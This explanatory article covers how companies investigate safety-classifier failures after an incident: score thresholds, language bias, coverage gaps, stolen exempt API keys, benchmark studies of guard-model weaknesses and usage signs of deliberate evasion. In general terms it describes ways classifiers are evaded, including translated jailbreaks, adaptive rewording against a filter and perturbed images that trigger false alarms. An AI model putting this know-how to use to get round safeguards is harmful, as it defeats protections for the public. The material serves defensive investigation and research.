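# Checking for abuse of safety classifiers after an incident

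## Safety classifiers and the questions asked after an incident

A safety classifier is a model or filter, separate from the main AI model, that scores requests or answers for harm and blocks those whose score passes a threshold. Companies that offer AI services such as chatbots and coding assistants run safety classifiers to keep their models from helping people build weapons, break into computer systems or do other serious harm. When a harmful answer gets through, the company has to find out why the classifier did not stop it, whether somebody caused the failure on purpose, and how many other harmful answers got through the same way.

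Such an investigation often starts from a single example. Microsoft warns in *Incident response for AI* that companies without good monitoring may first hear of a problem from social media or customer complaints. A screenshot of one bad answer could result from an occasional classifier error or from a group of people who have exploited the same weakness for months. To tell which, an investigator has to know how the classifier produces its results.

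### How a classifier reaches a verdict

An input classifier scores the user's request before the main model answers it. An output classifier scores the answer, usually piece by piece as the model writes, so that the service can cut it off partway through. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began with such a pair and later merged the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the merged version, an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request because some answers look harmful only when read with the request. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses for the company) found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate for the exchange classifier is less than half that for the pair, but with only two vulnerabilities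 found, the true ratio could be quite different.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of a stronger one. The lighter one is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same system, compares this to passing a doubtful case up to a manager. A flag from the probe leads to a closer check, and only that check can lead to a refusal. In a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the whole system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal and that the probe escalated about 5.5%, so more than nine exchanges in ten never reached the stronger classifier. An investigator who has only the final verdict on a harmful exchange cannot tell whether the stronger classifier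 scored it too low or never scored it.

Many services also search their traffic afterwards, which is called offline monitoring. It finds answers too late to stop them. But Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that a monitoring classifier does not have to keep up with a live conversation, so a company can use a larger and more accurate one. This makes it well suited to rechecking what the real-time classifier let through.

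Whatever its position, a classifier turns a text into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Write *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold. The classifier blocks when *s* > *t*, and it can go wrong in two ways:

- A miss, or false negative, is harmful content with *s* ≤ *t*. The miss rate is P(*s* ≤ *t* | harmful), the share of harmful content that passes.
- A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless content with *s* > *t*. The false-alarm rate is P(*s* > *t* | harmless).

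For a given classifier, moving the threshold *t* reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose four harmful requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and a harmless question about chemistry homework scores 0.65. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier blocks three of the four harmful requests and the homework question. At 0.7, it allows the homework question but misses two harmful requests instead of one.

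*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, shows how a company balances catching jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get a system to do what its safeguards are meant to block) against raising false alarms. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed under fixed limits. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own service, refusals rose by 0.38%.

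Figures like 0.38% and 0.05% are easy to misread after an incident. They count blocks, most of which are false alarms on ordinary traffic. They don't measure misses, because the classifier doesn't flag what it misses. Companies measure misses on collections of known attacks, which may differ from what real abusers send.

Unlike changing the threshold, retraining a classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier on its model Claude Fable 5 and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer blocked biology requests in the company's own tests. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with a wide safety margin, blocking almost all biology, so the drop reflects a looser policy as well as a more accurate classifier. Because such an update changes the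 classifier, an investigator who tests today's version may get the wrong answer about how it behaved in June, before the update.

### Bias, random error and unfairness

A classifier is biased if its error rate changes with a feature unrelated to harm, such as language, dialect, length or format. Benchmark studies have measured such biases. A classifier biased toward misses in language B misses harmful content more often in B than in language A: P(*s* ≤ *t* | harmful, B) > P(*s* ≤ *t* | harmful, A).

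Suppose translating any of the requests above into another language lowers its score by 0.20, while the threshold stays at 0.5. The four harmful requests now score 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15, and the classifier misses the last two. The request at 0.40 passed only because of the translation, but the one at 0.15 would have passed in the original language too, where it scored 0.35. A miss in the weaker language is therefore not yet evidence that the language caused it. The investigator has to know whether an equally harmful request would also have passed without the feature.

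If the errors are random with respect to language, the classifier misses the same share of harmful requests in every language. A persistent attacker may still get something through by trying often enough, but choosing a particular language does not improve the odds. If the classifier is biased and misses a larger share in some languages, an attacker can improve the odds by using one of them. Bias exploitation means deliberately giving requests a feature for which the classifier errs more often.

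People also use the word "bias" to mean unfair treatment of social groups. A classifier that blocks harmless messages more often when they are in a minority dialect is biased in both senses. A classifier that misses more harm in very long requests has a bias that attackers can exploit, but it doesn't treat any social group unfairly. In the translation example, the harmless homework question's score falls from 0.65 to 0.45 and the question gets through, so speakers of that language get fewer false alarms than other users and appear well treated. But if the harmful answers are aimed at people who also speak that language, those people have less protection than anyone else. An audit that compares only false alarms across groups would overlook the missed harm, which matters most after an incident.

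### What could have happened

In a hypothetical case, a service handled 10,000,000 exchanges in the affected window, the period in which people could have used a suspected weakness. Of these, 1% were in a less common language, language B. Somebody reports one harmful answer to a request in language B, and the investigator knows nothing else yet.

The classifier may have run and failed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users sometimes trick them on purpose. In the hypothetical case, the failure could be a chance miss in language B, bias exploitation by someone who had learned that the classifier is weak in that language, or a jailbreak that works in any language, used by someone who happened to write in this one. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by reach. Minor ones unlock only behaviour close to the permitted line, narrow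 ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones open a whole class of harms. A narrow jailbreak would leave traces around one topic, while a universal one could turn up across many.

Getting the main model to drop its own refusals is different from getting past the classifier. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post showed only the familiar trick of coaxing a model past its refusals, and that the classifiers run independently of the model. That describes the design accurately, but independence doesn't guarantee that the classifiers catch everything a coaxed model writes, so after a real incident the investigator has to check the classifier's own record.

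An incident may also involve a coverage gap, which is traffic on which the classifier did not run or could not act. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large one. Stolen access can have the same effect. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its real-time classifiers, so someone who steals an exempt customer's API key (the credential with which programs log in to the service) does not have to evade them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially those from exempt organisations. The Next Web also reports a related case in which Anthropic, after an outside tip in April 2026, confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most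 capable, without blocking classifiers for biology.

Finally, everything may have worked as intended, because the policy never forbade the content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, argues that topics such as cyber abuse or self-harm each contain both harmful and legitimate use. It therefore specifies what the classifier should allow (journalism, victim support, defensive analysis) as well as what it should block. In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers should block everything in the first two categories and much of the third. Fraud and scams without malware are outside their scope, though other classifiers cover some of the topics on Anthropic's out-of-scope list. A fraudulent letter may therefore do real damage without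 counting as a miss by a cybersecurity classifier. Because companies revise their policies, the relevant version is the one in force on the day of the exchange.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about the hypothetical case.

| Explanation | Log of the reported exchange | Same request in the main language | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance miss | Score at or below the threshold | No steady difference between languages | Misses scattered over languages and accounts |
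| Bias exploitation | Score at or below the threshold | The classifier blocks it | Harmful requests bunched in language B, from people who chose it for that purpose |
| Another jailbreak | Score at or below the threshold | It passes as long as the jailbreak is in it | The same way of prompting in several languages |
| Coverage gap | No score, or a flag with no block | The classifier blocks it wherever it runs | No blocks at all on one route, product or set of accounts |
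| Stolen access | No score if the key was exempt | The classifier blocks it for an ordinary account | A sudden change in how one key or account behaves |
| Policy never forbade it | Any score the policy allows | It passes | Similar answers throughout, without blocks |

The rows describe tendencies, and more than one can apply to the same incident. The contractors' key, for example, involved both stolen access and missing classifiers. An attacker can also translate a known jailbreak into a language where the classifier is weak, in which case testing the jailbreak or the language alone may not reproduce the result.

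### Three questions in order

Investigators need to find out whether the classifier failed, whether anyone exploited the failure, and how far the abuse went. Each question needs different evidence, and a yes to one doesn't answer the next.

A classifier has failed on an exchange when the policy forbade the content, the classifier ran on it, and the score stayed at or below the threshold. Investigators can check this for a single exchange from the policy text and the log, if the service kept them. If the classifier never ran, the fault is in how the company connected it to its traffic, and retraining it will not help.

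A well-measured bias and a confirmed harmful answer do not together establish that the requester exploited the bias. Suppose the classifier did fail, and tests show that it misses far more in language B than in other languages. A requester with bad intentions may have written in language B simply because it is his mother tongue. He would benefit from the bias without having exploited it, and perhaps without knowing of it, yet his exchange would match the first two columns of the bias row in the table exactly. Only behaviour over time distinguishes him from someone who went looking for the weak spot. For instance, an account might normally write in another language and switch to language B after a refusal.

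Proof of exploitation also doesn't show how much abuse occurred. The person who found the weakness may have used it once and reported it, or may have passed it on to hundreds of others. The extent of abuse is the number of harmful exchanges, accounts and victims in the affected window, including those not yet found, so a single proven case establishes only a minimum. The extent is still unknown even if nobody exploited the weakness, because a biased classifier also misses harmful requests from people who don't know about the bias, and their victims are harmed just as much.

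A first count of incidents can be too low if the search misses relevant records. In an example unrelated to classifier abuse, Anthropic searched in 2026 for cases in which its model Claude had affected outside parties during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, investigated the three incidents it found, and disclosed them on July 30. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

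### The place of these checks in incident response

A company cannot wait for full answers before it acts. Microsoft gives containment priority over investigation, but it wants the investigation to run alongside and not to wait until containment is complete. It divides the repair into three stages:

- Stop the harm. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, add filters or restrict access.
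- Widen the search. Over the next 24 hours they look for broader patterns and extend the protections to thousands of related items, mostly by automated means.
- Fix at the source. The company updates the classifier, adjusts the model or changes the system, and this takes as long as it takes.

The three questions do not match these stages exactly, but the service needs some answers early. In the hypothetical case, the obvious emergency measure is to lower the threshold for language B, which would cause more false alarms for its speakers. A lower threshold does nothing if the classifier never ran on the route in question, and it does little against a stolen exempt key, which the service should cancel instead. It is therefore worth checking in the first hour whether the log holds a score at all. Evidence on exploitation and extent starts to come in during the wider search, and a good estimate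 of extent usually takes longer than a day. For the last stage, Anthropic says that adjusting its classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, but that the work takes weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness that calls for a new kind of defence.

Emergency measures also change the system under investigation. Once engineers have changed the threshold, they can no longer use the live service to test what it would have done the day before. They need to save the old classifier, its threshold and its policy before they change anything.

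Microsoft gives reasons why AI incidents are harder to reproduce than ordinary software faults, even when the old version is available. In ordinary software, the same input produces the same bad output, and engineers can trace it to a line of code. A language model may give a harmful answer to a prompt today and a harmless one tomorrow. To test an output classifier's original verdict, an investigator therefore needs the original answer, because if the request is sent again, the model writes a new answer and the classifier scores that one. There may also be no single cause to find, since training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and retrieved documents can act together to produce bad behaviour. Microsoft advises companies to accept an explanation that narrows the contributing factors without isolating one defect. It also recommends a watch period after each repair,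 because one passed test proves little about a system whose output varies, and says that lists of blocked inputs make a poor permanent fix because adversaries adapt.

The third obstacle is missing records. To protect users' privacy, many AI services log little, delete logs early and strip out identities, and Microsoft notes that these defaults leave investigators with less evidence. A later Microsoft playbook, covered in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, deals with reconstructing what happened inside the company's own AI products. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists what organisations should keep, including account and session identifiers, prompts, answers, model versions and changes to the guardrails. Where full prompts are too sensitive to store, it suggests keeping a redacted copy, or a hash (a short code computed from the text)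 together with the time, the user and the model.

Of the two substitutes, redacted prompts are more useful than hashes for checking classifier abuse. A redacted prompt still has a language and a subject, and a newer classifier can score it. A hash shows only whether two texts are identical, so a company that kept only hashes could search for exact copies of the reported request in language B but would miss anyone who asked for the same thing in other words.

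## Benchmark studies of systematic errors in safety classifiers

Researchers have measured how the errors of safety classifiers change with the language, subject and format of a request, and an investigator can use their results to decide which features of a reported exchange to examine first. Most of the measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts or conversations, each labeled harmful or harmless. Most of the classifiers in these studies are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained as safety classifiers and usually published for anyone to download.

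### From comment filters to guard models

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues found that a classifier for toxic online comments gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words appeared disproportionately often in the abusive comments in its training data. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, evaluates hate-speech detectors with 29 functional tests instead of a single accuracy figure. Each test covers one ability, such as telling an insult from a reply that quotes the insult to condemn it.

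Commercial filters still make such errors. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. As a result, they wrongly blocked reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hatred, and they missed hateful messages that used indirect language and named no group.

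The evidence on dialect bias in current guard models is mostly indirect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful-content detectors flagged African American English disproportionately. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. This is a reason to test for dialect bias after an incident, but reward models do a different job from safety classifiers, so the result can't show how large the effect would be in a classifier. The earlier work on detectors also concerns false alarms, not misses.

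### Familiar prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 prompts came from public collections, including jailbreaks shared in 2022 and 2023. Young added 145 new ones, many of which placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly overall, but only 33.8% of the new ones, compared with 91.0% of the public ones.

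Training on public tests could cause such a drop. If a guard model's labelled training examples include the test prompts or close copies of them, it can memorise that those texts are harmful. Its score on the public test then partly measures memorisation, which doesn't help it recognise harm in new prompts that have no counterpart in the training data. A similar drop can occur without any copying if developers keep choosing whichever version of a guard does best on the public tests.

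But Young's new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, which tend to state their harmful purpose openly. A guard that had never seen either set might still do worse on the new one. Young accepts that the gap doesn't prove contamination. A researcher would need new prompts in the public prompts' explicit style to separate the two explanations.

The gap also depends on the mix of prompts. Roughly 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. One can roughly correct for this by assuming that each guard is equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

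| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The two guards that did best on public prompts still lose more than half of their ability to catch harm on new attacks. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B loses very little, because it caught few harmful public prompts. Its reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. Young's claim that all the guards degrade substantially on new attacks is therefore too broad, but the warning about high public scores holds. A company that measures a 9% miss rate on public prompts has no good reason to assume the same rate during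 an incident.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of returning a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and some of these answers contained content it should have blocked. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did it in 11.1% of cases. A service that blocks a request only when the guard returns "unsafe" would let these requests through. The log would contain no valid verdict for them, which could look like a coverage gap even though the classifier ran.

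There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error on that set is about 8 percentage points. All the tests used single messages in English, and Young left out commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

### Differences between kinds of harm

An overall score also hides differences between domains. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. The researchers extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 official policies and had language models with weak safeguards write examples that broke each rule. They then generated a harmless example on the same topic for each harmful one.

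The study uses recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of harmful content that a classifier catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged content that is harmful. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high.

On social media content, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so the classifiers missed slightly more than half of the harmful examples. Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to have fewer false alarms in exchange for more misses. This also holds when measured by error rates. On a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, a classifier with these figures would flag about 20% of the harmless examples, well below its miss rate of 52%. The precision would not carry over to real traffic, however. If only 1% of traffic were harmful, about 2% of the classifier's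 flags would be correct, so an investigator could not treat flags in the log as confirmed abuse.

Scores vary widely around the averages. Under Instagram's rules, average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 86% of the harmful examples in finance but only 55% of those in code. An OpenAI text moderation service caught none of the harmful examples in finance, law or code. The service's own policy probably has no categories for most of them, in which case the benchmark measured a difference between policies. An investigator should rule out such a difference before calling a low score a weakness.

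A newer version of a safety classifier can be worse in some categories. Between the first and fourth versions of Meta's Llama Guard, average F1 under Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. A company that updated its classifier during the affected window may therefore have reduced one weakness while slightly worsening another.

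Kang and colleagues also tested the five strongest guards against attackers who add text intended to mislead the guard, using only harmful examples that all five had caught before the attack. After the attack, WildGuard missed 19.8% of them on average and Granite Guardian (5B) missed 92.8%. The guards missed a smaller share of examples involving practices that the EU's AI Act bans than of those involving less strictly regulated practices, and WildGuard missed almost none involving banned practices. An investigator who searches only the gravest category may therefore find few misses and conclude too early that the attack had little effect. Most of the policies in the benchmark come from Western institutions and global platforms, so the severity ranking may not fit other legal systems.

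### Why one study finds that filters work

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They assembled 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to the harmful prompts, tested these on seven main models, and checked whether six filters caught the request or the answer. At least one filter detected nearly every method.

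That summary needs qualifying because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt as well as every harmful one in the test without jailbreaks, and a filter that flags everything will detect any attack. The main finding still holds without PromptGuard. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the researchers used as a filter, let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of jailbreak method and main model, but it also flagged 14% of the matched harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts, but it let through between 0% and 48% of attempts, depending on the method and the main model. A service that runs only one filter can therefore miss attacks that another of the six would catch.

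The three studies give very different figures for the Llama Guard family. Xin and colleagues report that it caught 96% of harmful prompts without a jailbreak. In Young's test, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of all harmful prompts. Kang and colleagues measured the same model at 7.5% on code and 69.8% on cybersecurity. Some of the difference may come from versions and set-up, but the prompts probably matter more. The studies roughly agree where their prompts overlap. Xin and colleagues drew partly on JailbreakBench, a public collection of openly harmful requests, and Young's ten guards also did fairly well on it, with combined error rates between 8.9% and 27.8%, depending on the category.

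The attacker's behaviour explains much of the remaining difference. The main experiment by Xin and colleagues used jailbreaks designed to attack the main model, with no filter in mind. Kang and colleagues used attacks that had been adjusted with feedback from a model. In a small pilot, Xin and colleagues similarly took an automated attack that rewrites its prompt over several rounds and made it continue until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised its success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter, and increased the average number of rounds from about two to more than three.

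Both results can therefore be true of the same filter, which may stop most people who copy a known jailbreak but fail against someone who can see its decisions and keep trying. After an incident, the investigator needs information that benchmarks don't provide, namely whether the person could tell when the classifier had blocked a request and how many attempts the service allowed.

### Language and script

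Safety training and testing have concentrated on English and a few other widely used languages. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for ten African languages. They had language models write safety policies and conversations based on English queries from experts, such as health workers, teachers and lawyers, in six African countries. The assistant followed the policy in half of the conversations and broke it in the other half. The researchers used machine translation to produce the African-language versions. They compared three conditions: everything in English, a translated conversation with an English policy, and a translated conversation with a translated policy.

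| Guard model | F1, all English | F1, translated conversation | F1, both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

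Seven of the eight guards did worse in both translated conditions. The exception, PolyGuard, is a multilingual guard model unrelated to the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. The largest guard lost almost 30 more points when the policy was translated too, so the language of the instructions matters as well as the language of the conversation. The middle column is probably closest to a service that applies one English policy everywhere.

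These figures don't measure how often harmful content got through, because both misses and false alarms lower F1. The test sets also differ in size. After discarding poor translations, the researchers had 435 test examples in Swahili and only 39 in Nyanja, compared with 2,449 in English. Native speakers checked 20 examples in each of four languages. The drops are large enough to make language worth checking early in an investigation, but they are a poor guide to the size of the weakness in any one language.

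Findings on the main models' own refusals are less uniform. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards outside English tended to be slightly weaker, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and reports that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in less widely used languages. Severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme results. A garbled prompt may no longer contain a harmful request, or may be easier to answer, and either effect can be mistaken for model bias.

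*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score, and its developers designed their multilingual training data to remove it. A classifier with this shortcut would raise more false alarms in Arabic or Hindi and miss less harm there, so an investigator should not assume that a classifier misses more harm in every language other than English.

A miss rate can also depend heavily on the benchmark. On an English benchmark, HaloGuard's smallest model missed 9.5% of harmful content in the raw data and 3.1% in a version that its developers had "de-noised". The developers benefit from reporting the lower figure, though mislabelled examples are a real problem. If a classifier's miss rates in two languages differed by that much, differences in labelling alone could explain the gap.

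### Length and format

Long requests are harder to study because the usual benchmarks contain few of them. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a small guard that matched one three times its size that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, even when LeanGuard read only 512 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Na explains that most public benchmarks are short or have the decisive content near the beginning. A classifier that misses harm deep inside a long document could therefore score as well as one that catches it. A company that handles long documents has to test for this with its own traffic.

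Na also shows why guards with similar benchmark scores can have different miss rates in use. LeanGuard and the larger guard had almost the same average F1, 82.9 and 82.1. At thresholds that flagged only 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and the larger guard caught 10.1%. The larger guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they do little to separate doubtful cases. Real services can be stricter still, as the 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's trial shows. A benchmark result at a guard's default threshold may therefore be a poor guide to its miss rate in service.

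Format also affects how well guards perform. Kang and colleagues compared single statements or instructions with whole conversations. Of the 14 guards with usable scores, 12 did better on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity, by more than 5% on average. They suggest that the surrounding context makes the harm clearer. A service that sends its classifier only the latest message may lose that advantage.

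The instructions that developers place around a prompt before the guard classifies it can matter even more. Young tried seven templates for these instructions on five guards. Accuracy varied by one percentage point for Qwen3Guard-8B but ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. A company that saves the old classifier for an investigation should also save its template.

Many services also attach retrieved documents to a request for the main model to use. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares five guards' verdicts on the same queries with and without five retrieved documents, using 6,795 queries with documents attached. An investigator who suspects that retrieved documents affected a verdict can run the same comparison. If the documents are harmless and the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if the request is unlabelled.

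### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may also want the classifier to block harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), presented at a data-mining conference that August, studies this attack on four guard models that screen images together with text. In its scenario, a competitor or vandal posts subtly altered pictures of everyday scenes online. When legitimate users include these pictures in ordinary requests, the guard rejects the requests as unsafe, and the users may not know why.

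The researchers altered harmless photographs from two public datasets and paired them with realistic requests that they had not used when preparing the images. With the larger of two permitted levels of alteration, between 75.6% and 85.9% of attempts caused a false alarm, depending on the guard and dataset. They could also steer the false alarm towards a chosen category. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, 80.6% of attempts produced a flag for violent crime. Innocent users could therefore be falsely accused as well as refused, and a service that suspends accounts after repeated flags could suspend theirs.

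The attack requires full access to the guard's internal weights, which is realistic for guards that anyone can download but much less so for a company's private classifier. The altered images also rarely worked on other guards, with success rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. An investigator who sees a sudden rise in flags on ordinary-looking pictures could therefore run them through a second guard with a different image-processing component. If the second guard accepts nearly all of them, tampering is a plausible explanation, though an ordinary fault in the first guard could produce the same result. Ordinary image compression is not a reliable defence, since in one test it lowered the attack's success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%.

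### From a known bias to a particular incident

The measured biases differ in direction and strength of evidence, which affects how much weight an investigator should give each.

| Feature | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose in an unfamiliar or professional setting | More misses | Ten guard models, but only 145 new prompts |
| Less severe or less commonly covered harm | More misses, especially under attack | Nineteen classifiers on generated examples |
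| Less common language | Lower F1, with the share of misses unknown | Eight guard models on translated conversations |
| Non-Latin script | More false alarms where the shortcut exists | One developer's account |
| Minority dialect | More false alarms | Older filters and indirect evidence |
| Sensitive words in harmless messages | More false alarms | Five commercial services and several filters |
| Single message without its conversation | Lower F1 | Fourteen guard models in two domains |
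| Great length | Unknown | Few long examples in public benchmarks |
| Deliberately altered image | More false alarms | Four guard models whose weights the attacker had |

Investigators can use a measured bias to predict how a classifier's misses would be distributed if nobody had exploited it, but the bias does not prove that anybody exploited it in a given incident. In the hypothetical case from the previous section, 1% of exchanges were in language B. Suppose the classifier misses 40% of harmful requests in language B and 10% in every other language, and that harmful requests are equally common in all languages. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 100 are in language B, and the classifier misses 40 of those and 990 of the other 9,900. Language B then accounts for 40 of 1,030 misses, or 3.9%, which is almost four times its share of traffic, even though nobody chose the language to evade the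 classifier.

The bias alone would produce a share of 3.9%. A share of 30% would need another explanation, such as someone exploiting the bias or a local fraud ring whose members all speak language B, and benchmarks can't distinguish between the two.

The classifier in the incident may also differ from the one in the benchmark in its model, version, threshold or template, and the company may have corrected the weakness before the affected window began. To find out whether the bias existed at the time of the incident, the investigator has to run a paired test on the saved classifier, comparing its verdicts on two equally harmful versions of the reported request.

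## Signs of deliberate evasion in usage records

A paired test can prove that a classifier was weak in language B. Evidence of whether anyone deliberately looked for that weakness is in the service's records of what each account asked for, what the classifier blocked, and what the account did next. Most services keep only some of these records, and nearly every pattern that suggests evasion also has an innocent explanation.

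### What the records must contain

For each exchange, an investigator needs the text, the classifier's score and verdict, the classifier version and threshold in use, the account, and the time. If any of these is missing, the investigator cannot draw some conclusions.

| Missing record | What the investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Text of the request and answer | Whether the content was harmful, and whether two requests asked for the same thing |
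| Classifier score | Whether a harmful request passed narrowly or scored close to zero |
| Verdict | Whether the user met a refusal, and so had a reason to reword |
| Classifier version | Whether two scores differ because of the wording or because of an update |
| Threshold | How close a score of 0.48 came to a block |
| Account | Whether ten attempts came from one source or from ten |
| Time | Which attempt came first, and whether it falls in the affected window |

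Engineers who have the text and the saved classifier can recompute a missing score, but they can't recover a missing text from its score. The text is therefore the most useful record, and also the most sensitive.

A company that builds a product on an AI service may send thousands of customers' requests through one account, and together they can look like one very erratic user. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers send safety identifiers, which tie requests to individual end users. Assistants that use tools can take harmful actions even when a request looks harmless. For these assistants, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes tool calls and searches of document stores in its minimum list of records.

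### Suspicious patterns and their innocent explanations

The most obvious sign of evasion is an account that rewords a refused request several times, but people whom the classifier has wrongly blocked do this too. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions close to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The last version of the request is more informative than the number of attempts, because the investigator can check whether the user is still requesting something the policy forbids.

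Scores may also gather just below the threshold. Microsoft lists shifts in classifier scores among the signals that AI services should monitor. Users normally see only whether a request passed, so few can aim for a particular score. The scores gather there because people stop rewording once a version passes, and that version is often only slightly milder than the one before it. Harmless users stop at the same point. Some legitimate work also produces such scores without any rewording. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a hospital pharmacist's questions about overdoses might all score between 0.4 and 0.5. If the company lowered the threshold to 0.4 during the affected window, the investigator can check whether the cluster of scores moved down with it. If it did, people were probably reacting to blocks, though not necessarily with bad intentions.

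Accounts that share a prompt template may be coordinated. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. A shared template is evidence of a common source, but that source may be software or a public website used by unrelated people. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that outside privacy testers linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Descriptions of such groups can repeat phrases from a tool that many unrelated people use.

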